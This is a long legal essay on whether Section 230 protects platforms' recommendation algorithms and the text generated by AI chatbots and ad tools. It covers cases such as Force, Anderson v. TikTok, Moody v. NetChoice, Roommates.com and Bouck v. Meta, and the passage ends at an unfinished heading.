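In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families sued Facebook under a federal anti-terrorism law, alleging that its algorithms had delivered Hamas's posts to the users most likely to welcome them and had introduced like-minded users to one another. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ruled for Facebook. The majority reasoned that publishers have always decided where material appears and which readers it reaches, as an editor does when choosing a front page, and that Facebook was still acting as a publisher when it used algorithms to do this more precisely.

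Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part. He agreed that Section 230 protected Facebook from liability for failing to remove Hamas's pages, but he thought it did not protect Facebook's suggestions of friends, groups and posts. He compared Facebook to an acquaintance who phones an author, says he has read everything she and another writer have published, predicts that they would get along, and gives her the other writer's contact details. Most people would call him a matchmaker, not the publisher of the other writer's books. In Katzmann's view, a suggestion conveys a message that no user wrote, that Facebook thinks you will like this person or group.

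Three weeks after *Force*, the Ninth Circuit took the same approach as the *Force* majority in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*. Wesley Greer had used a heroin group on a website called Experience Project, which recommended groups to its members and emailed them about new posts. He met a dealer through the site, bought heroin that contained fentanyl, and died. The court held that recommendations and notifications help users communicate and are "not content in and of themselves".

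The Fourth Circuit took the same side in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025). Dylann Roof had murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. The daughter of one victim sued in strict product liability and negligence, claiming that Facebook's design had radicalised Roof. Goldman's *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)* quotes the majority's key reasoning, which was that she could not show the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favoured one type of content over another. This is close to the court's *Henderson* test, which also depends on whether the plaintiff objects to the content.

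Judge Allison Rushing, dissenting in part, thought that recommending a group or another user is "Facebook's own speech". According to MediaPost's *Shooting Victim's Family Asks SCOTUS To Revive Claims Against Meta*, the majority replied that the daughter had not alleged that Facebook recommended any specific hate group to Roof, or that he joined one because of a recommendation. Because that reply concerns the facts of her complaint, a plaintiff who can name the group and show the recommendation still has an argument in the Fourth Circuit. The court had also held that her claims failed under South Carolina law, as Meta (2025) pointed out when it urged the Supreme Court not to take the case. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025) reported that the justices declined to hear it that October. Declining a case does not mean the justices agree with the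 lower court's decision.

### What the Supreme Court has decided

In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether Section 230 covers targeted recommendations, but after hearing argument it declined to answer. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015, had argued that YouTube helped the group by recommending its videos. The Ninth Circuit had held that Section 230 barred most of the family's claims.

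The justices could avoid the question because of a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, over an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub. The Court unanimously held that Twitter, Google and Facebook had not aided and abetted the attack merely by letting the group's supporters use their services. Justice Thomas wrote that the recommendation algorithms appeared to match any content, whatever its nature, with whoever seemed likely to view it. The Gonzalez family's complaint rested on much the same theory, so the Court sent it back to the Ninth Circuit without interpreting Section 230. *Taamneh* therefore limits what counts as helping terrorists under one federal statute, but it does not settle whether a recommendation is publishing.

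A year later the Court discussed algorithms again, this time under the First Amendment. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove, demote or label posts. The Court set aside both lower court decisions because neither had considered the full range of services the laws covered. But Justice Kagan's majority opinion explained how the First Amendment applies to feeds like Facebook's main page. When a platform uses its own standards to decide which posts to show and in what order, it is making "expressive choices", as a newspaper does when it selects articles. The opinion did not mention Section 230, and it did not deal with feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online, without applying the platform's own content standards.

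Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the opinion, wrote separately about how automation might change the answer. She thought that if people at a company decide to remove certain views and build an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that just shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She was also unsure about a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, to work out what is hateful. In that case, no human may have made an expressive choice.

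According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, a federal judge in California in August 2026 denied a preliminary injunction against a state law that bars platforms from showing children algorithmic feeds without their parents' consent. The judge held, before any trial, that predictive algorithms which surface "interesting" content are not protected speech. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, objected that the judge had protected the removal of speech but not its recommendation. The distinction has some support in *Moody*, which dealt with platforms applying their own standards, but it is hard to maintain for a real feed, where a single ranking may reflect both the company's rules and the user's habits.

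### The argument in *Anderson v. TikTok*

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's For You page, the feed users see when they open the app, showed her videos of a "Blackout Challenge" that encouraged viewers to choke themselves. She died attempting it. A trial judge held that Section 230 barred her mother's suit and dismissed it. The Third Circuit revived the suit in August 2024, in the same decision that cast doubt on its earlier ruling for AOL over a user's disruptive program.

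The court reasoned from *Moody* that if a platform expresses itself by compiling other people's posts, then TikTok's selection of videos for Nylah was TikTok's own expression. Section 230 protects a service only for information "provided by another", so the court concluded that it does not bar a suit over TikTok's own selection. The court suggested that the answer might differ if Nylah had found the videos by searching, because TikTok would then look more like a repository of other people's material.

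*Moody* only partly supports the claim that recommendations are the platform's own expression, because the justices left open whether this applies to feeds that merely follow users' behaviour. The Third Circuit answered that TikTok's feed used more than Nylah's viewing history, since it also considered users' age and other demographic details. But a company can use someone's age to guess what she will watch without expressing any view about the videos. Whether TikTok was applying its own standards is a question of fact, and the court had only the complaint to go on at this early stage.

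Section 230 covers only other people's information, but a post can still be someone else's information after a platform recommends it. A newspaper expresses something by choosing to print a reader's letter, but the reader still wrote it. In the same way, TikTok's arrangement of videos can be its own speech while someone else remains the provider of each video. The harm to Nylah came from what the videos showed. If the same algorithm had filled her feed with cooking videos, her mother would have had no case.

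The Third Circuit's reasoning also has no clear limit. *Moody* treated removing posts and ranking them alike as expressive choices. If expression alone ended the protection, a platform would risk losing it whenever it enforced its own standards, while a service that carried everything unsorted would be safe. That would bring back the Prodigy ruling. Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, argues that this reasoning would shrink the statute to cover at most file storage services such as Dropbox. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice*, in the George Mason Law Review, likewise describes *Moody* as a victory for speech that *Anderson* turned into a risk of more liability. The EFF and five other organisations, including the Wikimedia Foundation, asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused in October 2024.

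The inference is stronger when a plaintiff sues over words the platform itself wrote, such as "People who liked this page also joined these groups", because the plaintiff then does not need to blame anyone's post. Katzmann and Rushing both made this point. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, proposed a different middle position in its brief in *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). It reads Section 230 as covering recommendations unless the platform materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful, in some way beyond amplifying it. On that reading, Section 230 would probably protect TikTok's recommendation of the Blackout Challenge videos, unless TikTok did more than show them to a child.

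### What the platform gains if *Anderson* is right

If a company loses Section 230 protection because its feed is its own expression, it can claim First Amendment protection for that expression. The mother would then be asking a court to award damages for TikTok's speech. She would have to show that the First Amendment doesn't protect the speech, as can be the case with defamation and incitement to imminent violence, or that the law she relies on is justified despite its effect on speech.

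In May 2022 a gunman who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and relatives sued the platforms he had used. A trial judge let the suits proceed, but a divided appeals court reversed that decision in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025) explains that the majority gave two reasons. It held that recommending posts is publishing, so Section 230 barred the claims, and that it is also an editorial choice protected by the First Amendment after *Moody*. Under the second holding, the platforms would win even if *Anderson* were right about Section 230.

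This wrongly assumes that the First Amendment protects as much as Section 230 does. The First Amendment allows some suits over a company's own words, including libel suits where the company was at fault. A company may also need evidence about how its feed works to prove that the feed is expressive, so it may have to wait longer for a ruling. It could lose both protections if a court accepts Katzmann's view that suggesting is not publishing and the California judge's view that a predictive feed is not speech. A platform in the Third Circuit may therefore do better by arguing that its feed expresses nothing, because *Anderson* removed Section 230 protection only from feeds that are expressive.

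New York's highest court upheld the dismissal of the Buffalo suits on 23 November 2026, by four votes to three, but did not adopt the lower court's reasoning on algorithms and left open whether recommending a post is the platform's own speech. It ruled for Meta, Google and Reddit because the gunman's acts were too extraordinary a result of how they had designed their platforms, according to Peltz (2026) in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*. It upheld the dismissal of claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan because the plaintiffs had not specified any addictive features of those services. The majority opinion is only six paragraphs long, according to Goldman (2026) in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*. Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, wrote that the court's earlier endorsement of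 the "traditional editorial functions" test "does little to answer" whether the conduct of modern platforms counts as such a function.

### The suit over violence against the Rohingya

The Ninth Circuit could not avoid the issue so easily, because it had already decided *Dyroff*. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), two women from the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority in Myanmar, sought at least $150 billion from Meta for themselves and others driven out by violence. They said that an algorithm Facebook introduced in 2009 promoted the posts that drew the most reactions, which tended to be hateful, and that the resulting likes and comments rewarded people for writing more of them. Judge Ryan Nelson illustrated the theory with a user who posts a recipe for fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story draws angry comments, so the algorithm shows it to more people,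 and the user learns to write more posts like it.

The court upheld the dismissal of the suit on 28 April 2026. It held that "matching users with content is publishing conduct", even when the user has not asked for it. The plaintiffs called the algorithm a defective product, but their complaint was about what the posts had incited people to do. They also argued, citing *Moody*, that the algorithm was Meta's own message. Nelson accepted that Section 230 might not apply if that were true, but *Dyroff* had already held that recommendations are not a platform's own content.

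The court also considered whether Meta had helped to develop the posts. A service loses Section 230's protection if it contributes materially to what makes them unlawful. The plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other popular posts, or that Meta had urged anyone to write them. As they described it, the algorithm promoted whatever was popular regardless of subject, like the algorithms in *Taamneh*.

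All three judges agreed that precedent required this result but thought the precedent too broad. They explained why in separate concurring opinions, which do not bind later courts. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would limit "publisher" to traditional activities such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter material. She compared a platform that recommends content to a direct marketer, matchmaker or recruiter, and agreed with *Anderson* that a platform's recommendations are its own speech. She urged the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its case law before a larger panel.

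Nelson, who wrote the majority opinion, said in a separate opinion that the court had "over-read" Section 230. He would restore the old distinction between publishers and distributors, and he found it unclear why algorithms should keep their protection after *Moody*. But he conceded that whether something is speech under the First Amendment and whether it is a platform's own content under Section 230 are distinct questions, and that neither his court nor the Supreme Court had reconciled them. The unresolved relationship between those questions is the gap in *Anderson*. Nelson also wanted to wait for a case about a modern, personalised algorithm, since he believed the 2009 version was not tailored to individual users. Berzon disagreed, citing the plaintiffs' allegation that Facebook recommended content according to users' interests.

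Goldman replied that promoting and recommending have always been central to publishing, since book publishers do more than print books. He also objected that the judges had sought out the Section 230 issue. The trial judge had dismissed the suit as filed too late, without mentioning Section 230. The appeals court never reviewed that ruling, so removing Section 230 from the case would not be enough to revive it.

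MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations* reported that the plaintiffs asked in May 2026 for a rehearing before 11 of the court's judges. Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. *Dyroff* is still binding. On 3 November 2026 a different panel rejected the argument that *Moody* had overruled it, in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), an unpublished decision that does not set precedent. The plaintiff said Instagram's algorithms had connected sex traffickers with vulnerable people, and the panel held that Section 230 barred that claim. But it let her pursue a separate claim that Instagram lacked an adequate way to report trafficking, because Meta could improve its reporting tools without necessarily monitoring posts. The Rohingya plaintiffs had similarly complained that Facebook let people post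 in Burmese but report posts only in English. They forfeited that argument because their lawyers barely mentioned it on appeal.

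## Who is the author of text that a generative model writes

In the cases about feeds, people made the harmful material. Hamas wrote the posts that Facebook spread, TikTok users filmed the Blackout Challenge videos, and the judges disagreed only about what the platforms added by showing this material. When a chatbot answers a question about stained tiles by recommending a dangerous mixture of two cleaners, no identifiable person has written the advice. Section 230 protects the chatbot's operator only if "another" information content provider supplied the advice and the operator was not responsible for creating or developing it.

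### What counts as helping to develop a post

Section 230 counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content as a provider of it. Several people can therefore be providers of the same sentence, and a company that shares responsibility with a user loses its protection for that sentence. Writing a sentence clearly counts as creating it. "Development" is harder to define, because in a loose sense a website develops everything it formats, sorts or displays, and that meaning would leave Section 230 with nothing to protect.

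The Ninth Circuit adopted a narrower meaning in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site matched people with spare rooms to people looking for one. Before using it, subscribers had to select from menus their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and their preferences for a roommate on the same points. Two fair housing groups sued, arguing that the law forbade housing providers to ask such questions or act on the answers. The profile also had an open box for "Additional Comments", where some subscribers wrote that they would not live with people of a particular race or religion.

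The court denied protection for the questions, which the site had written. It also denied protection for the menu answers, because the site had supplied the options and required users to choose one as a condition of service, and for a search system that used those answers to hide listings. The site kept its protection for the comments box, where it published whatever people typed. Some comments were more offensive than anything on the menus, but the site had done nothing to make them so.

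Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for the majority, held that a site becomes a developer of a user's post when it "contributes materially" to whatever makes the post illegal. In his example, an editor who corrects the spelling of a user's message or trims it for length keeps Section 230's protection, but one who removes the word "not" from a message saying that a named person did not steal an artwork is responsible for the resulting libel.

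Kozinski also addressed *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), in which the same court had protected a dating site. A stranger had used the site to post a fake profile of the actress Christianne Carafano, partly by answering the site's multiple-choice questions, and she received threats. The court had reasoned that no profile has content until a user creates it. Kozinski agreed with the result but thought the reasoning too broad. The dating site had supplied what he called neutral tools, which work the same way for lawful and unlawful uses, and nothing in its questionnaire invited libel. He added that an ordinary search engine does not contribute to discrimination when someone searches for "white roommate".

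In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), the gossip-site case, the Sixth Circuit adopted the material contribution test. It held that an act is not a material contribution merely because the content could not have appeared without it. The site's operator had chosen which posts to publish and added his own remarks, but he had not written the false statements.

### The argument that the developer is an author

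Courts worked out the material contribution test for cases where a user wrote something and a company then did something to it. A large language model composes the text itself. It predicts each word from the prompt and the words it has already produced, using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. Such models do not generally copy from any particular work, according to Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* The argument that Section 230 does not cover the result runs as follows:

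1. The words of the output did not exist until the model produced them.
2. The developer's system selected those words.
3. A company whose system selects the words of a statement is responsible, at least in part, for creating or developing it.
4. The developer is therefore an information content provider of the output, and Section 230 does not protect it.

Some defenders of AI companies argue that a chatbot's words are not meaningfully new, because the model learned them from other people and "remixes" third-party information much as a search engine rearranges it. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* answers that this argument should fail whenever a plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist in any form before the chatbot published it. It also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who has pointed out that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has come across.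 Reporters also learned English from other people, but we don't treat those people as the providers of the reporters' articles.

Courts have also refused to treat a company as a mere conduit when it builds something new out of other people's data. In the *Public Data* case, the Fourth Circuit allowed claims over summaries of criminal charges that the company had allegedly written itself. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) covers a suit accusing the data company LiveRamp of selling dossiers on individuals. The court held that LiveRamp was the provider of the dossiers it compiled, although much of the raw material came from elsewhere. Goldman dislikes the ruling, especially its suggestion that a company loses protection by "shaping" content.

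Jess Miers, a law professor who supports broad Section 230 protection, disputes the claim that the developer's system selects the words. In a 2023 Techdirt essay, Miers argued that the user's prompt drives the output and compared ChatGPT to search engines and autocomplete. *Carafano* offers some support for this view, since a chatbot, like the dating site in that case, has no content until a user enters something.

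How much of a chatbot's reply comes from the user depends on the prompt. If a person tells a chatbot to write that a dentist deals drugs, the user has supplied the libel and the model only the wording. If a person asks how to clean tiles and the chatbot answers with a poisonous recipe, the model has supplied the harmful content. For cases in between, Goldman has suggested in a paper that the law might treat model and user as "some kind of co-creators", as the magazine Reason reported. That would not help the developer, because the words "in part" in Section 230 mean that a developer with a real share in what makes a statement unlawful loses its protection even if the user's share is larger.

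Miers also told Reason that it is "hard to justify" liability where a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets round them. This is a persuasive argument about fault, and a court could apply it under negligence law, where reasonable care is a defence, but it is less relevant to who provided the words.

The most serious legal objection is that a company whose software selects words is not necessarily responsible for them. Courts have often protected companies whose software turned users' information into something no user had written. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the Ninth Circuit treated a star rating calculated from customers' reviews as the work of a neutral tool. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., protected search engines that had converted the addresses of fraudulent locksmiths into pins on a map. The case closest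 to a chatbot's error is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). A web page listed two unrelated Texas court cases one after the other, and Google's automatic excerpt joined the words "indecency with a child" from one to the name of Colin O'Kroley, who had no connection with that charge. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google.

*O'Kroley* shows that a company can keep its protection even when its software creates a false impression that its source did not contain. But every word of the excerpt appeared in the same order on the source page, and a reader could click through to see what had happened. The star ratings and map pins likewise followed a fixed rule applied to information that someone had supplied, so a misplaced pin was the fault of the locksmith who gave a false address. A chatbot's paragraph usually cannot be traced to its sources in this way. Under the material contribution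 test, the useful question is therefore whether the model added the part that makes the text unlawful, which is narrower than whether it wrote the words.

A developer can also argue that Section 230 protects it because the statute's definition of an access software provider includes tools that "digest" content, as a model does when it summarizes. But that definition only helps to establish that a company is the kind of service Section 230 can protect, and the protection still applies only to information that comes from someone else.

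### What the drafters and Justice Gorsuch have said

Cox and Wyden, who wrote Section 230, both think it does not cover generative AI. Cox told the Washington Post in March 2023 that the section would be no defence when ChatGPT creates content that someone challenges as illegal, because a protected service must not have contributed to creating the content. He was then on the board of NetChoice, the industry group behind the *Moody* case, so his view ran against his associates' interests. Wyden told Reuters the same year that the section protects companies that host and organise users' speech, and should not shield companies from the consequences of their own products. Courts give little weight to what legislators say decades after a vote, but these remarks make it hard for a company to rely on the drafters' purpose.

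During the oral argument in *Gonzalez* in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI now "generates poetry" and that such content goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting. He added that it is not protected, then asked the lawyer to assume he was right. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* takes this as a sign that the section does not cover chatbots. Gorsuch made the remark while leading up to a question about YouTube's recommendations, and the Court's decision did not mention it. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, a digest in a Harvard law journal, cites other justices' reluctance at the same argument to change the section's scope. Elena Kagan, for example, asked whether that was a job for Congress.

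### Advertisements that the platform helped to write

The first rulings on generated text came from advertising, where platforms give their customers AI tools for composing ads.

From 2019, scammers ran Facebook ads that used the name and face of Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire, to promote fraudulent investments. Forrest complained to the company for years. A California state court dismissed his suit in 2022, mainly under Section 230, according to Goldman's *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*. Forrest amended his complaint, Meta moved the case to federal court, and in June 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the whole case. In *Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that Meta's ad software might have shaped the ads in ways that "could at least potentially contribute to their illegality".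 The judge could not decide from the complaint whether it had done so, because that was a question of fact.

Two later cases reached Judge Richard Seeborg of the same court. Both arose from "pump-and-dump" schemes in the shares of small Chinese companies. Scammers use ads to lure people into WhatsApp groups, urge them to buy a stock, and sell their own holdings when the price rises. In *Bouck v. Meta* the plaintiffs were investors who had lost money. One ad appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, promoting a free training group that boasted of daily returns of 30 to 40 percent. The investors said that scammers had used Meta's tools to make different versions of the Subramanian ads. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, describes three of the tools:

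- Flexible Format picks the images, the layout and the place where each user will see the ad.
- Dynamic Creative takes the advertiser's pictures, text and buttons and recombines them for each viewer.
- Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to alter images, write new versions of the text and add buttons, such as a link to join a WhatsApp group.

The investors also relied on a test by a Reuters journalist, who asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad aimed at people interested in "making 10% weekly returns". It produced ads that repeated the phrase and added new lines, one of which promised steady weekly income "with our proven system". On 24 March 2026 Seeborg held that the investors had plausibly alleged that Meta created some of the false statements itself. Meta argued from *Carafano* that its tools were neutral and the scammers had provided the content. Seeborg answered that Section 230 protects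 a service that structures what its users provide, but not one that creates the information. He wrote that the tool would not have produced such language without the scammers' "inspiration", "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

Seeborg let the claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding and abetting fraud go forward, and dismissed the rest. The aiding and abetting claim required Meta to have known of the fraud. Seeborg thought a jury could find that it did, because the ads were "facially ridiculous" and had passed through Meta's review. Meta replied that software did the reviewing. Seeborg called this argument "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. Tushnet objects that his reasoning punishes a company for having automated review instead of none. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, complains that Seeborg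 did not address when a machine's owner knows what the machine has processed.

Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta* on the same day. The plaintiffs were financial professionals whose names and faces the scammers had used. The lead plaintiff, John Suddeth, had appeared in fake ads for a company whose shares then lost about 90 percent of their value within minutes. The plaintiffs argued that Meta had "developed" the ads by using its algorithms to show them to more people. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". Following *Dyroff*, he held that Meta's targeting tools were neutral and that the scammers alone had chosen to fake the endorsements.

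The professionals argued that Section 230's exception for intellectual property covered their claims over the use of their names and likenesses. Seeborg rejected this because the Ninth Circuit limits the exception to established federal rights such as patents, copyrights and trademarks. Their claim that Meta had misled people about safety failed because they had not alleged that Meta knew of a conspiracy from a source other than its work as a publisher. Section 230 did not bar their contract claim, but that claim failed because Meta's terms contained no specific promise that it could have broken. Seeborg gave them 21 days to file an amended complaint.

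The two groups got opposite results more because their complaints differed than because the conduct did. Both described the same kind of scam on the same platforms, but the professionals attributed the making of the ads entirely to the scammers. They also said that only Meta knew the full extent of its role, which may well have been true. The platform's records would show whether an AI tool composed a particular ad, but the victim can only guess. The investors got further because they identified particular tools and could show what one of them wrote when asked.

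*Bouck* is more convincing about text than about layout. "Our proven system" is a false statement of fact that the user never typed, and adding it is the kind of change Kozinski described in his example of an editor who deletes "not". Choosing between a feed and a story format makes no statement. Yet Seeborg took *Forrest* to mean that optimising an ad's appearance to win attention was enough of a contribution, in a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. That is hard to reconcile with his ruling in *Suddeth* the same day, because delivering an ad to the people most likely to respond also optimises it.

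Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, call the ruling unprecedented because it treats ads that a customer generated with a platform's tool as the platform's own creation. They note that Judge Seeborg could have reached the same result by finding only a material contribution by the platform. Goldman concludes more broadly that when a model's output goes beyond its index or the user's words, Section 230 does not cover the new part.

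No higher court will review that reasoning in *Bouck* soon, because Meta used it to get the case dismissed. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 bars many state-law class actions over false statements made in connection with buying or selling securities. Meta argued that if it had helped to write the ads, the investors were suing over its own false statements, and the act applied. Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case on 11 June in *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026). He reasoned that the investors could not claim both that Meta's misstatements had drawn them into the scam and that those misstatements did not matter to their purchases. Another judge of the court followed him in two similar suits in July.

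The securities act applies to investors' class actions, so it would not block a claim by someone whom a chatbot had told to mix cleaning products. The earlier ruling on authorship did not depend on the act. But Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that the March decision made no findings of fact and binds no other court. The decision's value therefore depends on the quality of its reasoning.

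Section 230 still covers AI that sorts other people's posts. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), another Northern District judge held that X, formerly Twitter, did not lose protection for its moderation decisions by using AI to make them. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), the judge found no authority to the contrary. *Ryan* is consistent with *Bouck* because software that removes a post adds no words to it.

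### From quotation to invention

Advertising tools fall in the middle of the range of things a model can do with other people's words. Henderson and colleagues argue that any analysis of Section 230 is "intimately wrapped up in the technical details" of a system's design, and the forum with the dangerous cleaning tip shows why. Suppose the forum has a dozen posts about stained tiles. One recommends the mixture, and another warns that it gives off poisonous gas.

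A system that only quotes the posts, word for word and with their authors' names, is effectively a search engine, and Section 230 should protect it. The case is harder when a model reproduces a passage from its training data without saying where it came from, as models sometimes do. If the passage is an exact copy of a stranger's post, the developer can say that the stranger provided it. But Section 230 is a defence, so, as Seeborg noted in *Suddeth*, the company bears the burden of showing that it applies. The developer would have to find the original, and most outputs are not copies of an existing text.

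Many chatbots and search engines now use retrieval, in which the system looks up documents and passes them to the model with the question, and the model writes an answer with links to what it found. If the answer faithfully restates the stranger's tip, the model has changed only the wording, and the stranger is still the source of the danger. The company then has a respectable argument for protection under the material contribution test, and the link strengthens it by letting the victim find the author. A court that followed Goldman's reading of *Bouck* would probably reject the argument, because it would look only at whether the text was new.

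If software summarizes all twelve posts and keeps the recipe but drops the warning, it creates an error that no post contained, which is close to deleting "not" from a sentence. Crowell & Moring lists summaries of user reviews among the features that courts may treat as new content. Under German law, the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google over a similar feature. Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that the court treated the overviews as Google's own content because they drew connections that did not appear in any of the linked sources. An American court would have *O'Kroley* to consider, but Google's software in that case did not write any sentences.

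When a user asks a model to improve a draft, authorship should depend on what the model changes. If it only corrects the grammar of a libellous review, the reviewer is still responsible for the libel. If it adds an accusation to make the review more persuasive, the developer is partly responsible, as in *Bouck*. The same reasoning applies to pictures. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes a suit by three teenagers from Tennessee, who say that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material. Whoever uploaded the photos asked for the change, but the photos were lawful until the software altered them.

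A developer has the least basis for attributing text to someone else when the model composes it freely. When the victim asked about tiles, the model wrote a paragraph using patterns from millions of documents, without restating any of them. Developers also train their models on people's ratings of earlier answers, so the style and content of a reply partly reflect what the company told its raters to prefer. That makes it harder to argue that the model is a neutral tool for passing along words from the internet. But this training doesn't show that the company encouraged the harmful part, since it probably told the raters to mark down dangerous advice.

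The case against Section 230 protection is clearest when a model invents facts. Henderson and colleagues report that an older version of ChatGPT falsely said that one of them, Mark Lemley, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. They suggest that the model linked Lemley with the subject because he has written academic articles about it. No source had made the accusation, and the user who asked about him had not suggested it. Under Section 230, an injured person can normally still sue whoever wrote the post, but would have nobody to sue if the law also protected developers from liability for accusations their models invent.

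A rule that protects quotation but exposes all other output to liability would also affect how companies build their systems. Henderson and colleagues urge courts to consider which technical designs their decisions reward. A company worried about liability might quote sources instead of summarising them, which would often be safer because readers could judge each post for themselves. But it might also quote a bad post rather than write a careful answer that corrected it.

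All of this assumes that the system is an interactive computer service, which must give multiple users access to a server. A chatbot on a website plainly does so. A model downloaded to a laptop and run offline may not, and its developer might then have no claim to Section 230 protection, whatever the model wrote.

### Businesses that use another company's model

Many businesses that offer a chatbot did not build the model behind it. If the cleaning forum pays an AI developer for access to a model and puts a chatbot on its own pages, the forum is a deployer. Unlike the developer, it can argue that if the developer is responsible for creating the model's text, the text comes from another information content provider and the forum merely published it.

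An early precedent favours the deployer. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), a White House aide sued AOL over a false story by Matt Drudge, a gossip columnist whom AOL paid $3,000 a month and promoted to its subscribers. AOL had the right to remove what he wrote. The judge thought it unfair for AOL to escape liability, but held that Section 230 protected it because Drudge, not AOL, had written the story. Paying for the text and profiting from it did not make AOL its author. By the same reasoning, a forum that buys answers from an AI developer and displays them unchanged would be protected.

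Few deployers are so passive. Deployers usually write standing instructions that tell the model what role to play and what to avoid, and they often supply documents for it to draw on. If a forum instructs its chatbot always to suggest a home remedy, it has contributed to the poisonous one in a way that AOL did not contribute to Drudge's story. It has not contributed in that way if it only tells the chatbot to be polite.

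It also matters who runs the model. The Ninth Circuit held in *Batzel v. Smith* (2003) that a person provides information under Section 230 by handing it over in circumstances that suggest it is for publication online. A developer whose servers send finished answers to a customer's site for display seems to meet that description. A developer that releases its model's weights for anyone to download does not obviously provide the text that a forum later generates on its own machines. The forum looks more like a writer using a powerful word processor, and the maker of a word processor does not provide the text people type on it.

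If courts accept the deployer's argument, Section 230 would shift liability to the developer, which can change the model. That may be sensible, but it would do little for a victim injured because of how the deployer set up the chatbot, unless the court found that the deployer had contributed to the answer.

### Whether any court has protected a chatbot's answer

No American court appears to have applied Section 230 to a chatbot's own output. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring called the use of the defence for generative features that transform or summarise content an issue of first impression, meaning no court had yet decided it. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that courts were handling many of the first suits over conversational AI on theories that do not involve Section 230.

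This is partly because defendants have not always raised Section 230. OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI*, a libel suit over an accusation that ChatGPT made up, under ordinary libel law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a dead teenager, the chatbot company Character.AI had not claimed Section 230 as a defence, according to a lawyer quoted in Fortune (2025). The lawyer took this as a sign that the company doubted the defence would work. The omission may also have been tactical, because a company that wants First Amendment protection for its chatbot's words has a better case if they are its own expression, and Section 230 would require it to argue that someone else provided them.

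OpenAI has since argued that Section 230 bars the claims in a suit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT (1001rss, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a reposted NBC News report). A judge must still rule on that defence. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the section at the motion to dismiss when plaintiffs allege that AI tools contributed materially to unlawful content. If trial judges keep refusing, an appellate ruling could be years away, because companies in the Ninth and Tenth Circuits normally cannot appeal before a final judgment, and many of these suits will settle first.

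## False statements about people made by chatbots

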